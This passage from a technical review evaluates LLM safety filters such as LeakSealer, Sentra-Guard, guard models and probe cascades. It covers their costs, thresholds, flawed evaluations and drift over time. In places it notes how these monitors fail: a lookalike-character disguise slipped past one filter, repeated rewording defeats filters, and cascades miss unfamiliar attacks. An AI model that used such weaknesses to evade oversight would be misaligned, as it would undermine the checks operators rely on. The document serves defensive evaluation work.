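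The two systems also use people differently. LeakSealer's reviewer labels old conversations in advance, and the filter then handles every live case without human review. Sentra-Guard's reviewer decides live cases that the filter can't classify confidently. This can prevent harm that LeakSealer's reviewer would discover only in the next batch, but somebody has to be on duty whenever the service is running. If 1% of 100,000 daily prompts needed a minute of review each, that would take about 17 hours of reviewers' time every day. Sentra-Guard's reviewers also never see the filter's confident mistakes, whereas LeakSealer selects exemplars and outliers for review without regard to any classifier's confidence.

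### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is malicious, C_fp the cost of blocking a safe one, and C_fn the cost of letting a malicious one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_fp, and releasing the answer has an expected cost of *p*C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{fp}} < p\,C_{\text{fn}}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{fp}}}{C_{\text{fp}} + C_{\text{fn}}}.$$

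Suppose each wrongly blocked answer leads to a help desk call that costs the shop $4, and a leaked address costs it $196 on average. The threshold is then 4/(4 + 196), so the filter should withhold any answer with more than a 2% chance of being a leak. Panebianco and colleagues report the dynamic stage's precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5, which would be right only if both mistakes cost the same.

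This rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. An SVM, for example, measures distance from a boundary, which a further step has to convert into a probability. Even a well-calibrated score becomes wrong if attacks are rarer in live traffic than in the training data. If *s* is the score and *b* the share of malicious conversations, the corrected probability satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b_{\text{live}}/(1-b_{\text{live}})}{b_{\text{train}}/(1-b_{\text{train}})}.$$

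Suppose the shop added known attacks to its log before training, so that 8% of the records were malicious, but only 0.1% of live conversations are. A live conversation with a score of 0.5 then has a 1.1% probability of being malicious, which is below the shop's 2% threshold, so the shop should release the answer. The probability reaches 2% at a score of 0.64. The correction assumes that attacks look the same in the log as in live traffic, and that safe conversations do too.

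As a third option, an operator with reviewers on duty can request a review. If a review costs $1 and the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are as follows.

| Probability of a leak | Release | Withhold | Review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.20 | $4.00 | $1.00 | Release |
| 2% | $3.92 | $3.92 | $1.00 | Review |
| 50% | $98.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | Review |
| 90% | $176.40 | $0.40 | $1.00 | Withhold |

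With a review cost of C_r, review is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{C_r}{C_{\text{fn}}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_{\text{fp}}},$$

which for the shop means a probability between about 0.5% and 75%. This band is far from symmetrical around the 2% threshold, because releasing a leak costs so much more than annoying a customer.

If reviewers miss one leak in ten, the top of the band falls from 75% to about 13%, because above that level withholding the answer automatically is cheaper than risking the reviewer's mistake. The band also has to fit the number of reviewers available, and the $1 should include the cost of keeping the customer waiting.

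Operators can also make false alarms less harmful. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (Muhaimin and Mastorakis, 2025) proposes a filter that adds a warning to malicious prompts instead of refusing them. The filter looks for any of 550 suspicious words, patterns that suggest encoded text, and manipulative phrasing, and also runs a zero-shot classifier. If it judges a prompt malicious, a program adds summaries of research on attacks to the prompt before the protected model answers. One of the patterns would apparently match any eight-digit order number. Refusing such prompts would block many of the shop's customers, but with this filter a false alarm adds little more than some extra processing. However, the model under attack still makes the final decision.

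### What each check costs to run

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most useful cost figures. It times several prompt filters and converts the times into costs at Amazon's cloud prices for December 2025. The SVM and LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, use word counts and run on an ordinary processor. The other three are language models of increasing cost, which run on a graphics processor (GPU).

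| Filter | Time per request | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.4 ms | about $0.20 |
| LightGBM | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

These figures assume that the machine is always busy and handles one request at a time. The cost per request would be higher for a service with little traffic, and could be lower for a busy one that processes requests in batches.

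Panebianco and colleagues call LeakSealer lightweight but report no running times or costs. The classifier itself is fast and needs no special hardware, but it can run only after the embedding model, which has 400 million parameters. On a GPU, computing the embedding would probably cost about as much as running DeBERTa-v3 or Gemma-2B, roughly $8 to $14 per million requests. If cost is proportional to size, a guard model with 8 billion parameters might cost four times as much as Gemma-2B.

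The embedding model could be slow without a GPU. Mamba-130M, which is only a third of its size, took 1.7 seconds per request on an ordinary CPU. But Mamba has an unusual design, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast other models run.

More recent cost figures for larger LLM judges come from a neighbouring field, web security. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested language models that screen requests to websites for attacks and decide which ones need a closer look. At ten million requests a day, one model, Jev, would cost about $93,000 a year (about $25 per million requests), and another, Clef, about $614,000 (about $168 per million). The harmless requests were at most 1,000 characters long, so conversations with long answers would cost more.

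All of these amounts are small compared with the cost of mistakes. At $196 per leak, even Clef would pay for itself by preventing one extra leak in a million conversations. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would cost the shop almost $4,000 per million conversations. An operator with costs like these should choose the most accurate filter it can find and consider running cost second. LeakSealer's low running cost matters more where mistakes are cheap, or where the alternative is a judge as large as the protected model.

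Delay may be a better reason to prefer a small filter, but published times may not be comparable. Hasan and colleagues report 47 ms per prompt for Sentra-Guard and 385 ms for a zero-shot classifier used alone, apparently the same kind that Sentra-Guard runs as one of its three checks. A system that waits for all three checks cannot be faster than the slowest. Even their simple keyword filter took 63 ms, so they probably measured these times under different conditions.

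### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The large AI companies reduce cost and delay with a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and an expensive one examines only what the first cannot settle. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, summarises their published designs. Anthropic's first system put one classifier on the input and another on the output. In Anthropic's own tests, it cut the success rate of artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The next version screens all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check that reads the prompt and reply together.

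OpenAI described a similar arrangement to guard against biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a relevant topic. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI has since started monitoring all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for misaligned behaviour, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

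Google DeepMind has published the most detail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set two thresholds, much like the review band, but with a language model in the reviewer's place:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{safe} & \text{if the probe's score is at most } \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if it lies between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if it is at least } \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

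They tested this on prompts that might ask for help with cyberattacks. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. One cascade did better than Flash while using about a fiftieth of the computing power. The probe adds almost no computation because the protected model has to compute the activations anyway. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, but a company that pays to use another company's closed model cannot build one.

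The shop would need a cascade that works from text, such as Majhi and colleagues' GuardChain. It checks prompts against a list of suspicious patterns, runs LightGBM on the rest, and sends prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65 to Mamba-130M. On attacks from familiar sources, only 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba. But the cascade's F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.97 for LightGBM alone. The pattern list settled 18% of prompts before they reached LightGBM, so LightGBM could not correct any mistakes among them.

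The cascade did far worse on attacks from unfamiliar sources. LightGBM classified 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so most of the attacks never reached Mamba. The cascade caught about 40% of them, whereas Mamba alone caught 97.5%. The cascade saved about $3 per million requests, far too little to be worthwhile when each leak costs the shop $196.

The choice of first check made a similar difference in *Escalate or Close*. Jev alone flagged 99% of one family of attacks, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's own folder. When a first check passed only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the share flagged fell to 79% with a small language model as the first check and to 19% with a classifier based on short strings of text. Neither had seen this family of attacks in training. With a set of rules not trained on any attacks, the share was 97%. But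 the same rules gave most attempts to bypass a login a score of zero, and the cascade flagged only 29% of these attempts.

An operator could use LeakSealer's classifier as the first check and send uncertain cases to an LLM judge. The classifier's embeddings may help detect reworded attacks better than word counts can, but Panebianco and colleagues tested the filter only on its own. The operator would need to set the lower threshold most carefully, because no later check would catch an attack that scores below it. The operator could estimate how many attacks are missed this way by also sending the judge a small random sample of cleared conversations.

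## What the experiments measured and what they leave untested

Panebianco and colleagues measured LeakSealer's accuracy on three data sets and compared it with Llama Guard 3 and four LLM judges. LeakSealer was the most accurate on two of the three, but the tests gave it advantages over the other systems.

### The three data sets

The OpenAI moderation set contains 1,680 texts with labels for several kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and violence. Panebianco and colleagues count a text as malicious if it has any of these labels, and their published scores imply that about 31% do. ToxicChat contains 10,166 exchanges, of which about 8% are malicious.

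They built the PII set themselves because most language models have trained on the Enron e-mails, a public collection of real company correspondence that researchers often use to test for leaks. A model that reveals an address from an Enron e-mail may be reproducing it from its training data instead of copying it from a retrieved document. A program invented identities and inserted them into 1,000 invoices and 1,000 prescriptions, and a language model wrote 100 work e-mails. The database also included a few product datasheets, instruction manuals and scholarship rankings.

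People then wrote questions about these documents. For each question, a search program picked the three documents that best matched its wording, and the model answered. The 1,048 records come from only 524 questions because the system answered each one twice. About half of the answers leaked something.

The table gives F1 scores for both stages. The dynamic results come from records held back from training, and the other systems only judged the records in each test.

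| System | OpenAI, static | OpenAI, dynamic | ToxicChat, static | ToxicChat, dynamic | PII, static | PII, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Ministral judge | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 judge | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
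| LeakSealer | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

On the OpenAI set, LeakSealer's AUPRC was 0.83, lower than Llama Guard 3's 0.90 and the scores of two of the judges. Panebianco and colleagues suggest that LeakSealer had too little data to learn from, and that the language models may have been trained on the set. Neither explanation fits the other results well. LeakSealer got its best score on the PII set, which is even smaller. The language models did badly on ToxicChat, although it had been public since 2023 and they could have been trained on it too.

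The LeakSealer paper adds that its system is free of this bias because it involves no pretraining. The system's classifier is not pretrained, but another team pretrained its embedding model on large amounts of text.

A simpler explanation is that hateful and violent content looks much the same across services, so a general-purpose guard already detects it. A log from one service may then add little.

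### Purity and what one big cluster would score

Panebianco and colleagues also report purity, which measures how well clusters separate malicious records from safe ones. If *C*ₖ is a cluster, *T*ⱼ is the set of all malicious or all safe records, and *N* is the number of records, then

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{j}|C_k \cap T_j|.$$

Each cluster contributes the number of records in its larger class. For example, a cluster with 16 attacks and 25 murder mysteries contributes 25 of its 41 records.

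LeakSealer's purity on ToxicChat is 0.97, but putting the whole data set in a single cluster would score 0.92, because 92% of the records are safe. Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance probably explains the high figure. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between 0.92 and a perfect score of 1 LeakSealer closed.

| Data set | Purity of a single cluster | LeakSealer's purity | Share of the gap closed |
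|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.69 | 0.85 | about 50% |
| ToxicChat | 0.92 | 0.97 | about 60% |
| PII | about 0.5 | 0.77 | about 50% |

By this measure, the clusters are about equally good on all three data sets.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because LeakSealer treats each outlier as a cluster of one, which is always pure. A program that put every record in its own cluster would score 1.0 without finding any groups. Almost 8% of the records on the published ToxicChat map are outliers.

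The outliers also inflate LeakSealer's static F1 scores, because the simulated reviewer supplied their true labels, whereas Llama Guard and the judges had to predict every label. Scoring only the unreviewed records would show how well the labels spread to them.

### An uneven comparison

For the dynamic test, Panebianco and colleagues trained the classifier on a random 80% of each data set and tested every system on the rest. LeakSealer could therefore learn from about 8,100 ToxicChat records what its labellers meant by "toxic". Llama Guard 3 had only its fixed categories, which the researchers extended to cover personal data. The judges received written instructions with one worked example for ToxicChat and three for the PII set.

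A moderation tool can score much higher on familiar data. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, tested OpenAI's moderation tool on both public data sets and reported an F1 of 0.79 on OpenAI's set and 0.25 on ToxicChat. Part of the gap arises because malicious records are rarer in ToxicChat, which lowers F1. But the tool's developers also labelled the OpenAI set according to their own policy, so the tool and the test used the same definition of forbidden content.

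The instructions may also have lowered the judges' scores on ToxicChat. Panebianco and colleagues told the judges to flag any exposure of personal data, such as an e-mail address or phone number, but ToxicChat's labels cover only toxic content and jailbreaks. A judge that followed its instructions and flagged a harmless conversation because it contained a phone number would have been marked wrong.

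An operator would have the same advantage as LeakSealer, because it can train a filter on its own log. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a filter fitted to one service can beat a general-purpose one, but much weaker evidence for LeakSealer's particular design. A better test would compare LeakSealer with an ordinary classifier trained on randomly sampled, individually labelled records, using as many labels as LeakSealer's reviewer provides. If the two did equally well, the clusters would still give the operator a usage map, but they would not improve the filter.

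Panebianco and colleagues use toxicity as a stand-in for jailbreaking, and list this among their limitations. Every jailbreak in ToxicChat is also labeled "toxic", but many toxic conversations aren't jailbreaks. The paper doesn't report recall for jailbreaks alone, and it can't be estimated well from the overall figure. LeakSealer's filter missed 37% of the malicious records. If a quarter of all malicious records were jailbreaks, the filter could have missed every jailbreak or none of them. The OpenAI set can't be used to measure jailbreak recall either, because it contains no conversations.

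The random split also makes the test easier, because near-copies, such as the many descriptions of bathroom taps, can end up in both the training and test sets. Because the split mixes old and new conversations, the test does not measure how the filter would handle attacks that appeared after training.

### The result on leaks of personal data

LeakSealer's best result came from its leak filter, which had a recall of 0.95, a precision of 0.88 and an AUPRC of 0.97. The highest recall among the other systems was 0.59.

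A fifth of 1,048 records is about 210, and about half of those are leaks, so a recall of 0.95 means that the filter caught about 100 of 105 leaks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 0.98, and even its low end is far above the other systems' recall. The interval for a recall of 0.59 is about 0.50 to 0.68, so chance is unlikely to explain LeakSealer's lead in recall. Llama Guard 3's slight lead in precision, 0.91 against 0.88, is not meaningful because it rests on only about 36 alarms.

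These intervals assume that the test records are independent, but pairs of records share a question. Panebianco and colleagues do not say whether they kept both answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they split the records without regard to these pairs, about four in five test records had the other answer to the same question in the training data.

How much this helped depends on the question. When asked for three features of a gyroscope, the model probably gave almost the same safe answer both times, so with one copy in training, the other would be easy to classify. But if the model gave out James Latham's e-mail address the first time and refused the second time, the two records have the same question and opposite labels, and a classifier that relied on the question would get the test record wrong. Keeping both records of each pair in the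 same set, either training or test, would remove this doubt.

All the invoices also follow one template, as do all the prescriptions. The shop might store addresses in delivery notes and chat transcripts as well, and the test cannot show whether the filter would recognise leaks from kinds of documents that were not in its training data.

The two results for Llama Guard 3 on the PII set are also hard to reconcile. The model received no training between the tests, but its recall was 0.46 in the static test and 0.31 in the dynamic one, while its precision rose from 0.82 to 0.91. If the static test covered the whole data set, a random fifth of the records would rarely give such different results. A stricter threshold would lower recall and raise precision, so the two tests may have converted Llama Guard's output into verdicts differently. Its AUPRC of 0.84 is fairer to compare with LeakSealer's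 0.97 because it does not depend on any one threshold.

### A classifier that outperforms its labels

The static stage labels 75% of the PII records correctly, and the classifier is supposed to learn from these labels. Yet 91% of the classifier's verdicts are correct, and Panebianco and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The classifier achieved a higher F1 score than the clusters on the PII set (0.92 compared with 0.77), the same score on the OpenAI set (0.74), and a lower score on ToxicChat (0.72 compared with 0.77).

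A classifier can sometimes correct errors in its training labels. If a reviewer mislabelled a quarter of the records at random, most of the records around each error would usually be labelled correctly, so k-nearest neighbours would assign the right label. But label propagation mislabels records in blocks, so a mislabelled record's neighbours are likely to be wrong in the same way. The classifier could still correct some errors, because it uses the 50 PCA dimensions and a record may have different neighbours there than in the ten dimensions used for clustering, but an improvement from 75% to 91% would be surprising.

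The published figures suggest that the test probably scored the classifier against the true labels rather than the propagated ones. The static stage's precision and recall imply that it marked over 60% of the records as leaks. In the dynamic results, every system's scores imply that about 50% of the test records were leaks, which fits the true labels much better.

Panebianco and colleagues may also have trained the classifier on the true labels, or used clustering settings that produced more outliers, each of which gets its own correct label. Either would explain the result but change what it means for the shop. If all the training records had true labels, someone would have had to read about 840 conversations, and the AUPRC of 0.97 would describe an ordinary classifier rather than a system that needs only a small sample. Training the classifier on each kind of label and comparing the results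 would answer the question.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

On ToxicChat, LeakSealer's filter had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.63. Since about 8% of the conversations are malicious, these figures imply a false-positive rate of

$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.63 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.84} - 1\right)}{0.92} \approx 1.04\%.$$

Suppose a service has a million conversations, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. If the filter's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, it will catch 630 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,400 false alarms, for a precision of about 6%. The estimate is rough because the false-positive rate comes from only about 20 false alarms in the test. Allowing for chance, the precision could be from about 4% to 9%.

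The same calculation for the other systems gives the following results. The last column assumes that 1 in 1,000 conversations is malicious.

| Data set | System | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | LeakSealer | 0.63 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| ToxicChat | GPT-4o judge | 0.46 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3 | 0.38 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| PII | LeakSealer | 0.95 | 13% | 0.7% |
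| PII | GPT-4o judge | 0.59 | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| PII | Llama Guard 3 | 0.31 | 3.1% | 1.0% |

LeakSealer still leads on ToxicChat, though about 94% of its alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a missed attack costs compared with a false alarm. In the shop's case, a missed attack costs 49 times as much, so blocking is worthwhile whenever more than 2% of alarms are correct.

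The leak filter looks much worse. In a million conversations with 1,000 leaks, it would catch 950 of them but wrongly withhold about 129,000 answers. At the shop's costs of $196 per leak and $4 per wrongly withheld answer, it would prevent $186,000 of damage and cause about $518,000. The AUPRC of 0.97 does not reflect this loss, because half the records in the PII set are leaks.

The shop's real false-positive rate would probably be lower than 13%, because most harmless questions in the PII set are about the same documents that contain personal data, whereas many of the shop's customers only want to know its opening hours. The shop could lower the rate further by raising the filter's threshold. But the test has only about 105 harmless records, so even if a higher threshold produced no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 wrongly withheld answers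 per million. An operator can measure the rate much more precisely by running the filter on a few thousand ordinary conversations without blocking anything.

### Newer guard models on ToxicChat

Llama Guard 3 was a weak baseline on ToxicChat, where two papers from September 2026 tested it alongside newer and older guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which hides some of the words in a text and tries to restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption made the hidden words easier to guess. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) introduced a small guard for Russian and English and compared it with 34 others.

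| Guard model | AUPRC, Lek et al. | F1, Lek et al. | F1, Oblakov et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.84 | 0.71 | not listed |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 0.85 | 0.78 | not tested |

LeakSealer's filter had an F1 of 0.72 on ToxicChat. Panebianco and colleagues give its AUPRC as 0.76 in their results table and 0.72 in their text, which probably repeats the F1 score by mistake. Both values are well above Llama Guard 3's AUPRC and well below WildGuard's. WildGuard came out in 2024, so Panebianco and colleagues could have included it in their comparison. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 600 million parameters, also has a higher AUPRC than LeakSealer, whose embedding model has 400 million. A guard of roughly LeakSealer's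 size can evidently rank ToxicChat's conversations better without any labels from the operator.

The comparison is only approximate. Lek and colleagues gave the guards just the user's prompt, whereas LeakSealer reads the prompt and answer together, and the two evaluations used different parts of ToxicChat. Some guards' training data may also have included test examples. Oblakov and colleagues found at least 3.2% of their ToxicChat test set in their own training data.

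F1 scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Llama Guard 3's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.54 in one of these papers and 0.30 in the other, while Panebianco and colleagues reported 0.48 and 0.50. The model's AUPRC was much more consistent, at 0.58 for Lek and colleagues and 0.56 for Panebianco and colleagues. This suggests the model ranked conversations about equally well in both tests, and that much of the difference in F1 comes from how each team set it up.

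Such scores proved sensitive when Oblakov and colleagues ran their own guard through two versions of their test program. On 945 answers, only 6.5% of them harmful, the guard raised 15 more false alarms and missed one more harmful answer with the second version, which lowered its F1 from 0.76 to 0.67. LeakSealer's lead on ToxicChat also rests on few malicious records, about 165, so its recall of 0.63 is hard to distinguish from the DeepSeek-R1 judge's 0.59. Its lead in precision, however, is too large to be due to chance.

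A guard can score high on ToxicChat and still block too many harmless prompts. Lek and colleagues also tested the guards on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 passed 95% of them, LLaDA-Guard 88%, and WildGuard 77%. Panebianco and colleagues did not test LeakSealer on such prompts. The shop would want to know whether its filter would block a customer who asks which spray kills wasps.

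No independent team appears to have published a replication of LeakSealer's results. The closest thing to a check is the agreement on Llama Guard 3's AUPRC, which suggests that Panebianco and colleagues tested this competitor fairly on ToxicChat but does not verify LeakSealer's own results.

### Sentra-Guard's near-perfect scores

Hasan and colleagues report much better results for their prompt filter, Sentra-Guard, which missed one of 24,145 harmful prompts and raised seven false alarms.

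The published figures are inconsistent. In a comparison with other systems, Hasan and colleagues give a detection rate of 99.996%, which matches one miss in 24,145. Their abstract gives 99.96%, which would mean about ten misses. Another table gives a recall of 99.97%, or about seven misses, and a precision of 100%, which is impossible with seven false alarms. The last two numbers make sense if someone swapped the columns, because 24,144 correct alarms out of 24,151 is a precision of 99.97%, and one miss gives a recall that rounds to 100%.

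The size of the test is a more serious problem than a swapped column would be. Hasan and colleagues call their main data set HarmBench-28K and say that they set aside 15% of it for testing. If it has 28,000 prompts, as the name suggests, the test should have about 4,200. But the test included 24,145 harmful prompts, almost six times as many, and the reported false-positive rate of 0.03% implies roughly 23,000 harmless prompts as well. Most of the test prompts must therefore have come from somewhere else, possibly from the data used to train Sentra-Guard. If so, the near-perfect score would largely measure memorization of the training prompts.

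The origin of HarmBench-28K is also unclear. Hasan and colleagues cite no source for it, and no data set of that name appears to be public. For a related "HarmBench v2.3", they cite a paper about a different attack method. The well-known HarmBench benchmark has only 510 test cases, according to the documentation of ai-blackteam, a tool for testing models. The same documentation lists 28,000 for another collection, *JailBreakV 28K*, so the name "HarmBench-28K" may combine the two.

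Hasan and colleagues use JailBreakV-28K to test whether Sentra-Guard works on unfamiliar data, and report an accuracy of 99.91%. The data would not be unfamiliar if their main data set were the same collection under another name, but there is no proof that it is. Each row of JailBreakV-28K pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version of it, and some requests appear many times. A random split of such data would put different disguises of the same request into both training and test sets, much like the paired questions in LeakSealer's PII set.

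The other outside tests have problems too. Hasan and colleagues report 99.89% recall on 100 harmful prompts from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. With 100 prompts, recall can only be a whole percentage, unless the figure is an average over several runs that they do not describe. On JailBreakV-28K, they report 99.88% recall, which means that 0.12% of attacks got through, but they put the attack success rate at 0.009%. By their definitions, these two rates should be equal.

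They also report detection rates for prompts in five languages and for four protected models, ranging from 94.3% (Arabic prompts to Mistral 7B) to 99.5% (English prompts to Claude 3 Opus). These figures are more believable than 99.996%. However, the rate for English prompts fell to 96.5% with Mistral 7B, although Sentra-Guard's algorithm reads only the prompt and its output cannot depend on which model would have answered. Hasan and colleagues may have used different prompts for each model, in which case the figures do not show how well the filter works with different models.

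The only measurement of what Sentra-Guard's human reviewers contribute is equally hard to interpret. Adding 500 new prompts to the system reportedly raised recall by 4.2% and cut false alarms by 11%. Recall can't rise that much from 99.97%, so it must have started lower, on data that Hasan and colleagues do not identify. They also don't compare this with adding 500 automatically labelled prompts, so the benefit of human labelling remains unknown.

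The comparison with rival systems adds little because Hasan and colleagues took several of the rivals' scores from other papers, which used different data. They acknowledge this beneath one of their tables.

The one harmful prompt that Sentra-Guard missed contained characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. This was one failure among 24,145 in the test, but an attacker who discovered it could try the same disguise on other requests. Neither Hasan and colleagues nor Panebianco and colleagues tested their filter against people trying to get past it. A filter is usually far less effective than its published detection rate suggests when attackers keep rewording their prompts until one gets through. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) cites recent studies which found that existing defences against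 indirect injection fail against such attackers.

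## Keeping the filter current, and data an attacker can influence

A filter trained on March's conversations must also work in April, when the shop may sell different products, attackers may have found new methods, and the operator may have changed its rules. Researchers call all of these changes concept drift, but each affects the filter differently, and clustering recent conversations reveals only some of them.

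### New topics, new attacks and new policies

Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of a conversation *x* in the log, and *p*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the operator's reviewer gives it the label *y*. New topics and attacks change *p*(*x*) because conversations that used to be rare become more common. A new policy changes *p*(*y* | *x*) because the reviewer labels the same conversations differently.

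New topics mostly cause false alarms. If the shop starts selling baby monitors, customers will ask how to watch a sleeping child from another room, and the filter will have no safe examples of such questions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, points out that operators usually choose a threshold by measuring false alarms on one set of harmless prompts. The same threshold may produce a very different false-alarm rate when harmless traffic changes.

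New attacks mostly cause misses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested four prompt injection detectors on several types of attack. The best, a general-purpose language model instructed to look for injections, missed 31% of direct injections and 80.5% of indirect hijacks. But it ranked hijacks above harmless text fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. A specialised detector, ProtectAI-v2, scored 0.42 on the same attacks, worse than chance, so changing its threshold would not have helped.

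| Change | Example | What re-clustering shows | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | Questions about baby monitors | A new cluster, if enough customers ask | Label it, retrain, recheck the threshold |
| New attack | A jailbreak that users copy from a forum | A new cluster or outliers, unless the attack resembles ordinary use | Label it, retrain |
| New policy | Staff e-mail addresses become public | Nothing | Relabel the affected records, retrain |

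Re-clustering cannot reveal a new policy because the policy does not change the conversations. The operator already knows about the policy, but the reviewer has to find every old record it affects, including those in the test data. An LLM judge is much easier to update in this case because the operator can add a sentence to its instructions.

### LeakSealer's update procedure

Panebianco and colleagues propose that the operator run HDBSCAN on recent conversations and send the new exemplars and outliers to a reviewer. The operator would then presumably propagate the labels and retrain the classifier, as in the first run. They argue that this is easier than the supervised retraining that other defences need, but they did not test it. They leave online training, in which a filter learns continuously, to future work.

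The proposal also leaves several decisions to the operator. If the classifier learns only from recent records, it may miss an old attack that returns. If the operator computes new PCA directions to capture new topics, the semantic fingerprints of all the old records have to be recomputed, so the operator needs to keep their full embeddings. The log also has to include answers that the filter withheld, or the attacks it catches will be missing from its next set of training data.

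Updates also take reviewers' time. At the ToxicChat map's rate of outliers, a shop with 5,000 conversations a week would need about one working day of review for each weekly update. The shop could save time by updating only when its traffic changes.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm for this purpose. A program compares the filter's scores on the latest *w* conversations with its scores on an earlier batch, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

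$$D_w = \sup_s \left|\hat{F}_w(s) - \hat{F}_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|,$$

where *F̂*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. If 95% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 80% of recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.15. The alarm detected 86.8% of the changes that Leong simulated, after an average of about 40 conversations when *w* was 100.

Most of those simulations switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far bigger change than the shop is likely to see. If the malicious share of its traffic rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a window of 100 conversations would contain one attack on average, which could change *D* by only about 0.01. The alarm would also miss an attack that the filter confidently scores as safe, because the scores would look normal. Leong describes a second test that compares embeddings and could detect some of these cases. The alarm would probably be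 more useful for new topics, but the shop would have to calibrate it on its own traffic. Without recalibration, false alarms rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic.

### Tests in date order

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a filter becomes outdated. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, trained a prompt filter on the first month and tested it on the rest in date order. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

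They then retrained the filter every week, using its own verdicts on the past week's prompts as labels. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this filter caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, and the one they never retrained caught 95.8%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt also gave 99.7%. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were malicious, about half of the self-labeled filter's alarms would be correct, compared with about 6% for LeakSealer on ToxicChat, though the data sets differ.

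The result depended on the type of filter, so it may not mean that every operator can do without a reviewer after the first month. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Filter | Never retrained | Retrained on its own verdicts | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), fine-tuned | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
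| Small classifier on an unchanged Llama model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The small classifier is the most similar to LeakSealer's, which also learns from a language model's output without changing the model. Learning from its own verdicts made the small classifier slightly worse, while learning from correct labels made it the best of the three. This is good evidence for keeping a reviewer, although LeakSealer's propagated labels are less accurate than the correct labels used in this test.

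The amount of initial data also mattered. When Piet and colleagues labelled only the first week and retrained every two months, the self-labelled filter did no better than one they never retrained, measured at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

The test probably made self-labelling look easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates according to users' votes and combined them with different harmful requests, so a popular template could appear many times, giving the filter repeated chances to learn it. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the filter and that the correct label for a prompt never changed, so the test did not cover new policies.

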